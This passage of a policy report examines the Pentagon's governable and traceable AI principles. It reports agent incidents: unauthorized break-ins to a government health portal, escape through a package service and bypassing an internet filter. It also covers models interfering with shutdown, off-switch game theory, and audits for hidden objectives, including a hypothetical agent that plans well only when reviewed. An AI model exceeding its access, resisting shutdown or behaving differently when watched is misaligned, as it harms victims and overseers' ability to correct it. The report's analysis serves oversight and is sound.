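The attack on Hugging Face involved a test of hacking, so it is less surprising that the agents hacked. A second case began with an ordinary research question. OpenAI had asked an experimental agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). When the agent had trouble getting the information, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and viewed non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

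The break-in happened on 18 June 2026, early on the 19th in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, about eight weeks later. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson said the company had been looking for misaligned activity, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Without the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI might not have read the logs of the agent's break-in.

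OpenAI then did not tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, when it wrote to a mailbox for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the message almost 36 hours later. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

The victim's monitoring failed too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look at why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent had entered through a public interface, and defenders who look for criminals may not be watching for an AI research assistant looking up a statistic about skin cream.

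In another case, two independent researchers, rather than OpenAI or a victim, discovered the problem. While searching the open web, they found two months of activity by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*. OpenAI's monitoring had not caught it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two, but these deadlines do little for incidents that nobody has noticed. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when, Fortune (2026) reported.

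### How far the commercial cases apply to military systems

A defender of the governable principle could point out that all these cases were discovered. The agents left records, OpenAI kept them, and outsiders noticed what the company had missed. The defender could add that OpenAI was running general-purpose agents with reduced safeguards, whereas many military systems do one narrow job and can have strict limits on their actions.

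A log made it possible to reconstruct the Medicare break-in eight weeks after it happened, and the department would be foolish to run an agent without one. But the "Governable" principle calls for systems that can "detect and avoid" unintended consequences, and in these cases detection came after the consequences. The number of known incidents also doesn't show how many others went undetected.

The military may not get the same help from outsiders either. Hugging Face had its own security staff and a reason to publish what they found, and anyone could read the wiki. Few people can see what happens on a classified network, and an adversary who saw an American system behaving strangely would have little reason to tell the Pentagon. The department does have observers that OpenAI lacked, the troops who depend on its systems. A unit that runs out of ammunition will report the shortage even if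 a planning agent forecast enough supplies.

The argument from narrowness is stronger. Software that can only label pictures can't break into another organization's computers, and engineers can build a defensive gun that is physically unable to fire outside a set arc. For systems like these, a short list of limits covers most of the harm the machine can do directly. The limits hold even if training gave the system the wrong objective and nobody has discovered it. They protect much less against harm that comes from people relying on the output. The promotion model takes no action that a limit could block, and limits that allow the recognizer's correct labels also allow its wrong ones.

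OpenAI's safeguards included limits too. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they needed software packages for their work, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal service that supplied the packages. The agents escaped through that service. Most useful agents will need some access of this kind, and the department already uses agentic software. The planning agent can't do its job without authority over the stock in the depots.

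## The ability to disengage or deactivate a system

Under the governable principle, the Department of Defense promises to be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system once someone has detected a problem. Disengaging a system means stopping its current action or taking it off a task, and deactivating it means switching it off. OpenAI could have done either to its agents on any day of June or July 2026, because it controlled the computers they ran on. A military system, however, may be in the air or out of radio contact, and the people who depend on it may be worse off without it.

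### The debate over the off switch

The ability to disengage or deactivate a system was the one part of the principles that the Defense Innovation Board debated at length in public. The Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that deliberations on the principles "swirled around" this issue and that seven members did most of the talking. Danny Hillis, who had pressed the issue, dialed in, and technical difficulties made the discussion harder to follow.

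Hillis wanted a guarantee that a human could deactivate any system, partly because AI can develop behavior that is "kind of self-preserving", Federal News Network reported. Milo Medin said afterwards that the draft had already allowed a human to do this, but that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there", according to Breaking Defense (2019).

According to Defense Daily, Michael McQuade agreed that the department needed an off switch, but he told reporters that stopping the system probably mattered more than whether a person or a machine did it.

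The main objection was that people may be too slow. According to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, the discussion seemed to center on whether the department would have to slow its systems down enough for people to intervene, which would often defeat the systems' purpose. The board concedes in its supporting document that humans cannot be "in the loop" all the time, because of the number of interactions, the time they take and the cost. Eric Schmidt's amendment, "human or automated", let the members agree on an off switch without agreeing that a person must always operate it.

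Schmidt also told the meeting that giving up human control would cross a line. That position is compatible with an automatic switch if people decide in advance what will trigger it. Medin, who had suggested separate hardware for the purpose, said that conventional software with fixed if-then rules could also supervise the less predictable AI. His example of the hardware was the interrupter gear on early fighter planes, which stopped the machine gun from firing whenever a propeller blade was in the way, faster than any pilot could have released the trigger.

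Hillis's guarantee would have been hard to give for every weapon, since the department already uses some, such as artillery shells, that nobody can recall after a certain point. The board did not want to hold AI to a stricter standard. But a shell's path is set once it leaves the barrel, whereas a weapon that keeps choosing among targets after launch could choose wrongly when nobody can stop it. The adopted sentence contains no exception for such weapons, and taken literally it would require a way to stop them too.

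### What a working switch requires

An off switch works only if five conditions hold. Someone or something has to notice the problem, have the authority to act on it, have a working link to the system, and act before the harm is done, and stopping the system has to be safe. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the switch would work only about 59% of the time.

It is easy to overlook who has the authority to stop a system. At OpenAI on 27 June, the staff who traced the alarm were advised to let the test go on. In a military unit, a junior analyst may notice a fault while the commander who can order the system off is several hours away. The department could let anyone at the controls stop a system without asking first, but it would have to accept more needless stops. It also could not punish people for them, or they would soon go back to asking.

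The link to operators matters most for systems that operate at a distance. Klare reported that, before the board finished its work, the Arms Control Association urged it to require autonomous systems to deactivate automatically when they lose contact with their operators. That rule would protect bystanders when the link fails, but it would also let an enemy with a radio jammer shut down the whole fleet. A commander might therefore reasonably want some systems, such as a ship's missile defenses, to keep working when contact is lost.

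Software raises a different problem because it may run on many machines at once. Medin told reporters that the department can't limit the scope of a system in cyber operations as it can in the physical world, and that linked systems may have consequences that are hard to understand. Stopping a program in one data center does not cancel the instructions it has already sent elsewhere.

Whether stopping a system is safe depends on what it is doing. A drone whose software halts in mid-flight will crash unless it has a simpler program that can land it. The Defense Innovation Board recommended engineering complicated systems so that people can cut off one part without bringing down the others, or for "graceful failure", where a system loses its functions in a controlled way. When a system has replaced human work, someone also has to be able to take the work back. If software has planned a headquarters'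 deliveries for three years, the staff may no longer remember how to do it, and will hesitate to switch the software off.

### Fifty actions in ten seconds

A fast system may act many times before an operator can disengage it. If it acts every 0.2 seconds and the operator needs 10 seconds to see an alarm, understand it and press the button, the system will take 50 actions in that time. Better training and a clearer display might halve the operator's delay, but the system would still take 25.

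Designers can change the system instead of the operator, at some cost:

- They can make it wait for approval after every fifth action. The five actions take one second and the approval takes ten, so the system completes 5 actions in the time it would otherwise have completed 55.
- They can hold each action for ten seconds before it takes effect, so that the operator can cancel everything in the queue. The system still completes five actions a second, but each arrives ten seconds late. That would hardly matter for supply orders, while a defense against incoming missiles would be useless.
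- They can add an automatic cutoff that trips after, say, three prohibited actions in a row. It would take 0.6 seconds and allow three bad actions, provided that someone had specified what to prohibit.

The automatic cutoff can pause the system instead of shutting it down for good, leaving a person to decide whether to restart it. If that person takes ten seconds to respond, the system loses ten seconds of work instead of taking 50 unchecked actions. Where a ten-second pause could itself kill people, neither pausing the system nor letting it run is safe. Brookings noted that Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, has pointed out that the speed of communications and processing favors leaving people out of such decisions.

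How much the 50 actions matter also depends on whether anyone can undo them. An operator can correct 50 mistaken database entries with some inconvenience, but can't take back 50 shots. It therefore makes sense to require human approval for irreversible actions and let the system take the others at full speed.

### Interruptions that don't distort learning

A system that keeps learning while in use may also learn from being interrupted. The Defense Innovation Board called it "no easy task" to interrupt such a system without teaching it worse behavior. The Board recommended designing for "safe interruptibility" where appropriate, and cited work in reinforcement learning.

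*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, uses a warehouse robot to show how shutting a system down can change what it learns. The robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which its owners consider more important. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it receives no reward. The average reward for working outside is now at most 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. By protecting it from the rain, its owners have taught it to neglect the more important job. An agent could also learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

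Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behavior, not as an event in its environment. When the operator presses the button, a fixed set of instructions, such as "stop moving", overrides what the agent has learned. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

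Whether a learning method has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Both methods that Orseau and Armstrong examined in detail add the immediate reward to a discounted estimate of future reward. Q-learning bases that estimate on the value of the best action available in the next situation, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes there.

Suppose the robot steps outside, where carrying a box has an estimated value of 1 and standing still has a value of 0, and the operator forces it to stand still. With a discount of 0.9 and no reward for the step itself, Q-learning values the step outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Sarsa values it at 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the interruption makes going outside look worthless. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also prove that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with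 a small change, in which the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own learned behavior instead of the one the operator forced on it.

The proofs hold only in the long run and under certain conditions. The agent must face a finite number of situations, be able to reach each of them from any other, and keep trying every action in every situation. Constant interruptions could prevent that, so at first a press of the button takes effect only with some probability, which rises toward certainty. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, with its adjustable constant set to 1, the chance that the agent ignores the button at any given step would be about 14% after a thousand steps and 7% after a million. Because the draw repeats at every step, holding the button down would soon work, but that may be too late for an operator trying to prevent one irreversible action.

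They did not know whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible, and they named policy search, which adjusts an agent's behavior directly without estimating the value of each action, as an uncertain case. Their solution also does not cover scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, where the agent should prepare by finishing or handing over its work. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which the board also cites, extends the idea to groups of agents that learn together. The board considered this especially relevant to military use in open environments.

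These results address only whether interruptions distort learning, not whether a capable system with a goal of its own would accept being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator "has designed a correct reward function". If the reward is wrong, as it is for the drone in Colonel Hamilton's story, a safely interruptible agent learns to pursue it as effectively as if nobody had ever stopped the agent. The guarantee also adds nothing for a system that has finished learning before the department fields it.

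Orseau and Armstrong address the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. They prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an ideal agent, one that no real computer could run, that learns to do well in any predictable environment a computer could simulate. This is a good counterexample to the claim that every highly capable agent must resist. It doesn't show that agents trained in other ways won't resist, because the result depends on designers keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns to optimize. An agent that plans as if nobody will ever interrupt it also has no reason to keep its off switch working, and might break it by accident.

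### Whether a system has reason to accept the switch

If a system chooses actions by how well they serve a goal, and it can't reach that goal while it is off, preventing a shutdown will often score well, even if the system has no survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies what would give such a system a reason not to disable its off switch.

The model has a human and a robot that is considering one action. The robot can act without consulting the human, shut itself down, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

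Suppose a robot's proposed action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who judges correctly allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does best by waiting and leaving its off switch alone, because it learns from the human's decision.

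The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and a human who makes mistakes can eliminate it. In the table below, the human makes the wrong decision equally often for good and bad actions.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
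| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 gains nothing by letting a human decide whether to stop it. If the human wrongly stops 5% of good actions, waiting for the human is worth 9.5 on average, and bypassing the human is worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing the human is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

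Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies defers more and achieves less, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. A planning system with thousands of possible schedules would therefore lose more by deferring than a system with two options.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out how human error affects their model by assuming that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the original result with a general solution for any pattern of belief and error, in which the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

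A more damaging objection is that the human and the AI may have different information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each observes only part of the situation, and the AI may then have an incentive to disable its switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, planning software might have a report that a road is clear but be unable to pass it on in time. A commander without the report might sensibly stop a convoy that ought to move, so software designed only to serve the commander's interests would do better by not asking. Some simple measures meant to make the AI defer may also have the opposite effect. The department often buys AI because it can process more information than its people can, so such differences in information are likely to be the norm.

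*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticizes the original for not being fully developed in game-theoretic terms. It models the human as sending the robot a message about their preferences, and shows that the human has no incentive to lie. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed out that the robot in their model can learn about the human's wishes only from the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

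All of these versions assume that the robot is trying to serve the human, but a system with a misaligned objective is not. Suppose the robot's score counts only its own task, the action earns 10 points, and the human would stop it 40% of the time. Waiting for the human's decision then earns an average of 6 points, while bypassing the human earns 10. The human's refusal gives the robot no useful information and only lowers its score. Developers can't simply program a learned system to serve the human. In tests since 2025, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

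### Disengaging the four example systems

The target recognizer would be easy to stop. It only labels pictures, so it can't prevent anyone from switching it off, and the analysts could still identify vehicles by eye. They might not need to deactivate it, because suspending its use whenever it snows would deal with the fault and let them keep using it in clear weather. Once someone has noticed the mistakes, the main obstacle is that the analysts may not have the authority to stop using it.

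The promotion model, which may run only once or twice a year, is also easy to switch off. But switching it off doesn't help the officers it has already marked down. They need a way to challenge their rankings, and the Defense Innovation Board recommended mechanisms of redress for personnel who dispute such evaluations. Going back to human selection panels wouldn't necessarily be fairer, since the model learned its bias from them.

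Hamilton's drone story shows how much depends on what a system does when it receives no signal. In the story, the drone may fire unless told not to, so it benefits from destroying the communications tower. If a separate piece of hardware kept the weapon locked until it received permission, destroying the tower would leave the drone unable to fire. The enemy could then disarm the drone by jamming it, which is also a drawback of the Arms Control Association's proposal. The lock also wouldn't change the drone's objective, so a sufficiently capable drone might do better by getting permission dishonestly, for instance by reporting a nonexistent missile site.

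Switching off the planning agent would be technically easy, but many people might be reluctant to do it, because the agent supplies every unit in a region and its hoarding leaves only some of them short. Switching it off would stop the good orders along with the bad ones, and the staff who used to plan deliveries may have moved to other jobs. Keeping it as an adviser without the authority to issue orders would be safer, since people would again review each schedule. Its schedules would probably improve at once, because it learned to plan well under review. The staff might then conclude that the problem was over and restore the agent's authority.

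### Withdrawal before release

Stopping a system is much easier before anyone depends on it. In September 2026 OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and gave up a planned release. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, a category it defined broadly. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

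Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

The conditions for a working switch were easier to meet here. OpenAI ran the models on computers it controlled, its own managers could order the pause, and no customer had yet built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra. It also had weeks rather than seconds to decide. But pausing meant delay while competitors kept working, which may be why such decisions are rare. The department would face similar pressure if it held back a system that troops were waiting for.

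The governable principle doesn't require this kind of withdrawal, because its clause on stopping systems applies only to deployed ones. The department can still refuse to accept a system or cancel the program, but only if someone has seen a reason to. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's failings in its tests, but the planning agent's trials would not have revealed its failings, so the department would have fielded it.

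## What the traceable principle lets people see

The planning agent passed its trials because it behaved faultlessly as long as staff reviewed its schedules. An auditor could still examine its training data, its scoring rule and its developers' notes. The traceable principle calls for such material to exist and for people in the department to understand it.

### Who has to understand a system, and how well

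In its draft, the Defense Innovation Board wrote that the department's AI engineering discipline should be "sufficiently advanced" for "technical experts" to understand the technology, development processes and operational methods of the department's AI. The department changed "technical experts" to "relevant personnel" and applied the principle to each AI system it develops and deploys. Under the draft, a department with one excellent laboratory might have met the standard even if nobody there had looked at a particular system.

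"Relevant personnel" can include operators, commanders and program managers. In its discussion of the responsible principle, the board gave a reason to include them. It compared a commander's decision to use an AI system to consent, which counts only if it is voluntary, intentional and informed. Commanders and operators who know too little about how a system behaves can't fairly be held accountable for using it.

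The new wording also has a drawback, because it doesn't require any "relevant" person to be an expert. A supply officer may know which depots the planning agent controls and how to overrule it, but be unable to read its training code. If every relevant person is like that officer, the department could claim to have kept its promise even though nobody in it could judge how the agent was trained.

The principle requires methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation to be auditable. These are all things that developers do or write down, and the list does not include the system's objective. The principle also requires an understanding of the technology, but only an "appropriate" one. Someone could argue that this must include knowing what the technology aims at, but hardly anyone understands a large learned model that well, so the department would be in breach with most of the advanced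 AI it uses. On explanations of a system's output, the board wrote that the level should depend on the mission, and that perhaps no assurance is necessary where no life, well-being or property is at risk.

### Datasheets and model cards

For the development phase, the Defense Innovation Board recommended datasheets and model cards, which Microsoft, Google and IBM were then trying out. In a datasheet, the people who assembled a dataset answer standard questions about why they collected it, what it contains, whom or what they sampled and when, how they cleaned and labeled it, which uses it suits, and when others should stop using it. A model card describes the finished model, usually summarizing its training, known risks and test scores.

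The board noted that the department may both create and use the same data. That makes datasheets more useful, since one office's pictures can end up in another office's project years later. If the target recognizer's datasheet listed clear weather for every picture, a unit in Alaska would know before the first snowfall that the recognizer might be unreliable in snow.

But a datasheet can contain only what its writers noticed. If every missile launcher in the pictures happened to stand on sand and every truck on grass, the recognizer might learn to tell sand from grass, and the developers might never think to mention the ground. The board also wanted developers to write down their assumptions about the sensors, the operating environment and the older systems the AI would work with. It warned that these assumptions may interact in uncertain ways, so it treated the documents as an aid to testing,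 not a replacement for it.

### Probes, reviews and logs

Some systems keep learning from new data after the department fields them, and the Defense Innovation Board conceded that nobody can trace all of that data. It suggested automatically testing these systems with hypothetical cases throughout their life cycles, to check for bias, brittleness and signs that conditions have changed since training. Testers could give the promotion model the same 200 invented records every month, in pairs that differ in one detail, such as membership of a women's professional association. If the scores within a pair differed, the detail would be affecting them, and if the gap grew from month to month, the model would be changing.

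The board thought the results of such probes could provide a sufficient history of a system's operation, which is too optimistic if the system has a concealed misaligned objective. Probes show only how the system answers cases that testers invent, and an agent that makes acceptable plans whenever it sees signs of a reviewer may treat a probe as one.

In an after-action review, the military goes back over an operation to learn from it. Doing this for AI requires stored data, and the board noted that small systems in the field may not have room for much. A drone that takes two pictures a second, at 5 megabytes each, produces 360 gigabytes in a ten-hour flight. Keeping one picture in a hundred cuts that to 3.6 gigabytes, but leaves only a 1% chance of having the picture behind any particular mistake. The drone could keep only the pictures in which it detected something, but then reviewers would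 have no record of the targets it missed.

The board also proposed logging who uses a system and with what authority, and for some systems, the purpose. These logs are mainly a check on people. If a commander used a tool built to predict equipment failures to rank mechanics, the logs would show it. They could also show that another program had started using a system's output. If software that assigns officers to training courses began using the promotion model's scores, the model's bias would spread to those assignments, and its owners might not know without a log.

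### What the developers chose and what the system learned

These documents mostly record human choices, such as which data to gather, which score to use and which tests to run. What the system learned is stored in the numbers that training adjusted. With complete records, an engineer could repeat the training and produce a similar system without learning anything more about its objective.

Suppose the planning agent's developers trained it on 50,000 schedules and reviewers scored every one. The datasheet, the scoring rule and the test results would be the same whether the agent had learned to always plan well or to plan well only when its work is reviewed.

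An auditor could still use the records to decide which test to run next. A careful datasheet would mention that reviewers had scored all 50,000 schedules, and the auditor could infer that training had never given the agent any reason to plan well without reviewers. That inference would not be evidence that the agent hoards stock.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025), by researchers at Imperial College London and Amazon, describes the objectives that large language models (AI systems that generate text) implicitly optimize as "dangerously opaque" and proposes a method for inferring them. The method produces a range of possible objectives with a probability for each, which the auditor narrows with successive rounds of evidence. It also flags inferred objectives that rest on shortcuts. Such a method is needed because developers can't look up a model's objective in its documentation.

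Records would help most with the target recognizer and the promotion model. The recognizer's fault comes from a gap in its data. The promotion model's fault comes from the judgments of the old selection panels, which its developers used as the correct answers. With a good datasheet, an auditor could explain either fault, and could predict it before anyone used the system.

Anyone who reads the scoring rule in Colonel Hamilton's story can work out that the drone would earn more points without its operator. But they have to think to ask whether it would, and the people who wrote the rule evidently hadn't. Real scoring rules can also be much harder to read. Developers of language models often use a second model, trained on people's preferences, to supply the score. The rule is then itself a learned system, and an auditor who opens it finds another large set of numbers.

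The planning agent's file might show no problems. The agent's data came from real supply operations, its score measured approval by experienced logistics staff, and its test results were excellent. A sensible auditor could read the whole file and recommend the agent.

### Audits of models with a planted objective

If an auditor can't tell from the documents what a model learned, they can examine the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how well this works by giving a language model an objective and asking teams who did not know what it was to find it.

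The researchers trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the scoring models that developers use in training. According to the documents, reward models gave high marks to odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. The researchers then rewarded the language model for some of these habits, and it began to show others that it had read about but never been rewarded for. This suggested that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it had been taught that reward models favor. The researchers also trained it not to admit this when asked.

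Four teams then investigated the model, and three uncovered the objective. Those three had the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and its training data. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its replies. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behavior, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret.

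This is encouraging but thin evidence that access helps. Even if access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because the successful teams had both. The data contained a large hint, because the researchers had taught the objective with documents that described it. The planning agent's training data would include no documents about the advantages of hoarding. The teams also knew there was something to find, which an auditor in the department would not.

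*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a way of looking inside a model that takes fewer resources. Auditors build a catalog of internal features from a panel of other models, subtract what the catalog can account for in the model under audit, and study the remainder. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, from the Mistral and Qwen families: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, and slipping in praise for the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion. In the remainder, the features that revealed the objectives were on average between 5.2 and 21.8 times as active when a model was pursuing its planted objective as in comparison cases. The audit needed only a few hundred transcripts.

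The experiment was designed, though, so that each objective affected the model's answers to the audit's questions and was absent from the panel's models. The researchers therefore measured whether an objective leaves a trace while the model is acting on it. The planning agent is harder to audit because it would be doing nothing unusual during the audit. And if the panel's models had learned the same bad habit from similar training, the subtraction would remove the evidence.

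### Written reasoning as a record

An AI agent's most readable record is often its chain of thought. Investigators learned much of what they know about the attack on Hugging Face from this kind of record. But in September 2026, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less useful for monitoring.

A model produces its chain of thought in the same way as the rest of its output, whereas a flight recorder is a separate instrument that measures the aircraft. The chain of thought is good evidence of how the model reached its answer when the model can't do the task without writing out the steps and training hasn't rewarded reasoning for looking respectable. A more capable model may need to write out fewer steps, and logs won't contain the ones it leaves out.

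The loss is easy to miss because the logs don't get any shorter. One way to measure it is to plant known misbehavior in a model and count how often reviewers find it from the reasoning. Suppose they find 90 cases in 100 with an older model and 60 in 100 with its successor, and never flag an innocent log. With the older model, they would pass every innocent log but only 10% of those with misbehavior, so a clean review would cut the odds of misbehavior by a factor of 10. With the newer model, they would pass 40% of the logs with misbehavior, so a clean review would cut the odds by a factor of only 2.5. The department would have to repeat the measurement for every new version of a model, and planted misbehavior may be easier to find than real misbehavior.

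A buyer may also receive much less of a system's reasoning than the developer has. The vendor can show customers a summary or nothing, and reviewers who read only a summary depend on whatever wrote it.

### Models that the department buys

Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford University figures cited in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The records an auditor needs therefore often belong to a company. For the review, GAO interviewed officials at five agencies, including the Defense Department, and officials at all five described rights to data and intellectual property as a challenge. GAO also studied 13 purchases in depth, four of them military, but cautions that they don't represent federal buying as a whole.

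One of the four was Maven. Before awarding contracts, its officials had trouble deciding which rights the government needed. Lawyers, program staff and contracting staff met for two days to work out the language, but officials still wanted more training afterwards. To get new capabilities quickly, the department had funded Maven without well-defined requirements, and officials found they couldn't hold vendors to the weekly deliverables in the early contracts. Later contracts had more specific terms on data, and officials are adding performance requirements before they award the next ones.

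Maven's officials wanted the rights chiefly to keep future contracts open to competition. Some agency officials told GAO that the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring algorithms. That is sensible advice for changing vendors, since the government can take its labeled images to another company. But it only partly solves the traceability problem, because owning the images that Maven's analysts labeled would not entitle the department to inspect what a vendor had trained its model on before the contract began.

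The way agencies buy AI makes access harder still. Most of the contracts and agreements that GAO examined were for services, under which the vendor may run the model while the agency gets the output. Agencies also sometimes receive AI they didn't ask for, and so have written no terms for it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot with it. Even an agency that sets out to buy AI may have to use an existing contract to save time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did this for a planning tool and then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

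In July 2025 the Defense Department signed "other transaction" agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. Such agreements are generally exempt from federal procurement rules, and GAO had found earlier that they risk reducing accountability and transparency. They also attract companies that would otherwise refuse to work with the government, often because they worry about their intellectual property. The department could therefore lose access to some of the best models if it made stricter demands for records.

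### The contract templates of October 2026

The department now has standard language for demanding documents from vendors of language models, though it wrote that language to carry out President Trump's 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" rather than the traceable principle. The order requires language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who directs the department's contracting policy, sent buyers a memorandum with three templates. One is for choosing which disclosures an office needs, one is for telling bidders what to submit, and one supplies terms for the contract.

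The Defense Innovation Board would have welcomed the requirements themselves. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, vendors may have to provide an acceptable use policy, model or system documentation, user resources, and a way to report bad outputs. For riskier uses, buyers can also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards. The requirements also cover subcontractors. A vendor has 15 business days to answer a written notice about an output that seems to break the rules, and the department can act under the contract if the vendor won't correct the problem.

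*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House guidance behind the templates, advises agencies that requests beyond the minimum should focus on matters directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality, such as a vendor's results on pairs of politically opposed questions. Even full and honest answers to such requests from the planning agent's vendor would contain nothing about depots.

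Some of the disclosures, such as a summary of the training process or a benchmark score for honesty, would incidentally help anyone worried about what a model learned. The neutrality rule also addresses one kind of concealed objective, since it forbids developers to "intentionally encode" political judgments that users can't readily see. But the rule covers only intentional encoding, and nobody intends the planning agent's objective, so its vendor could truthfully certify that it had intentionally encoded no such judgments.

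The complaint procedure has a similar gap. People can notice and report a slanted answer about history, but a supply officer who gets a plausible schedule sees no problem to report.

Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reported concern that officials could apply the standard's broad wording unevenly and that it could deter smaller companies. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the department's January 2026 AI strategy, objects that the strategy made "model objectivity" a primary standard for buying AI without defining it. In a 2019 footnote about bias, the board wrote that no AI system is neutral about values, because its designers choose the data, the algorithm and the measure of success, and that constant emphasis on complete objectivity is misleading.

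Vought's memorandum is not binding for national security systems, a legal category that includes weapons and the command of forces, but it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where they can. It also refers agencies to other policies that cover them, including the department's Responsible AI plan and the directive on autonomous weapons.

GSA took a different approach in a contract clause that took effect on 19 October. The clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and suspend the model's use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can therefore look for problems that a vendor might not think to disclose. But the clause leaves logs and metadata out of its definition of "Data Outputs", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule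 On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), so an agency that wants logs for after-action review may need to negotiate for them separately.

Vought also advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights. Vendors have good reason to refuse, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. But a buyer who follows the advice starts out closer to the position of the team that failed in the Anthropic experiment. As a compromise, the department's auditors could examine a model on the vendor's computers without taking a copy.

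## How the Responsible AI Toolkit turns the principles into questions

The CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit consists largely of prompts to help project teams raise issues in time to act on them. The CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* sets out the questions stage by stage. For example, it prompts teams that buy AI to check that their requirements cover "access for model auditing", which a buyer has to negotiate before signing the contract.

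The office released the toolkit on 14 November 2023 as a key product of the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, according to the CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023). It is a web application whose main parts are a long series of assessment questions and a searchable list of tools that help answer them. The CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* calls this version a "minimum viable product", a first release with just enough to be useful. The designers drew on earlier worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the department, and on the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

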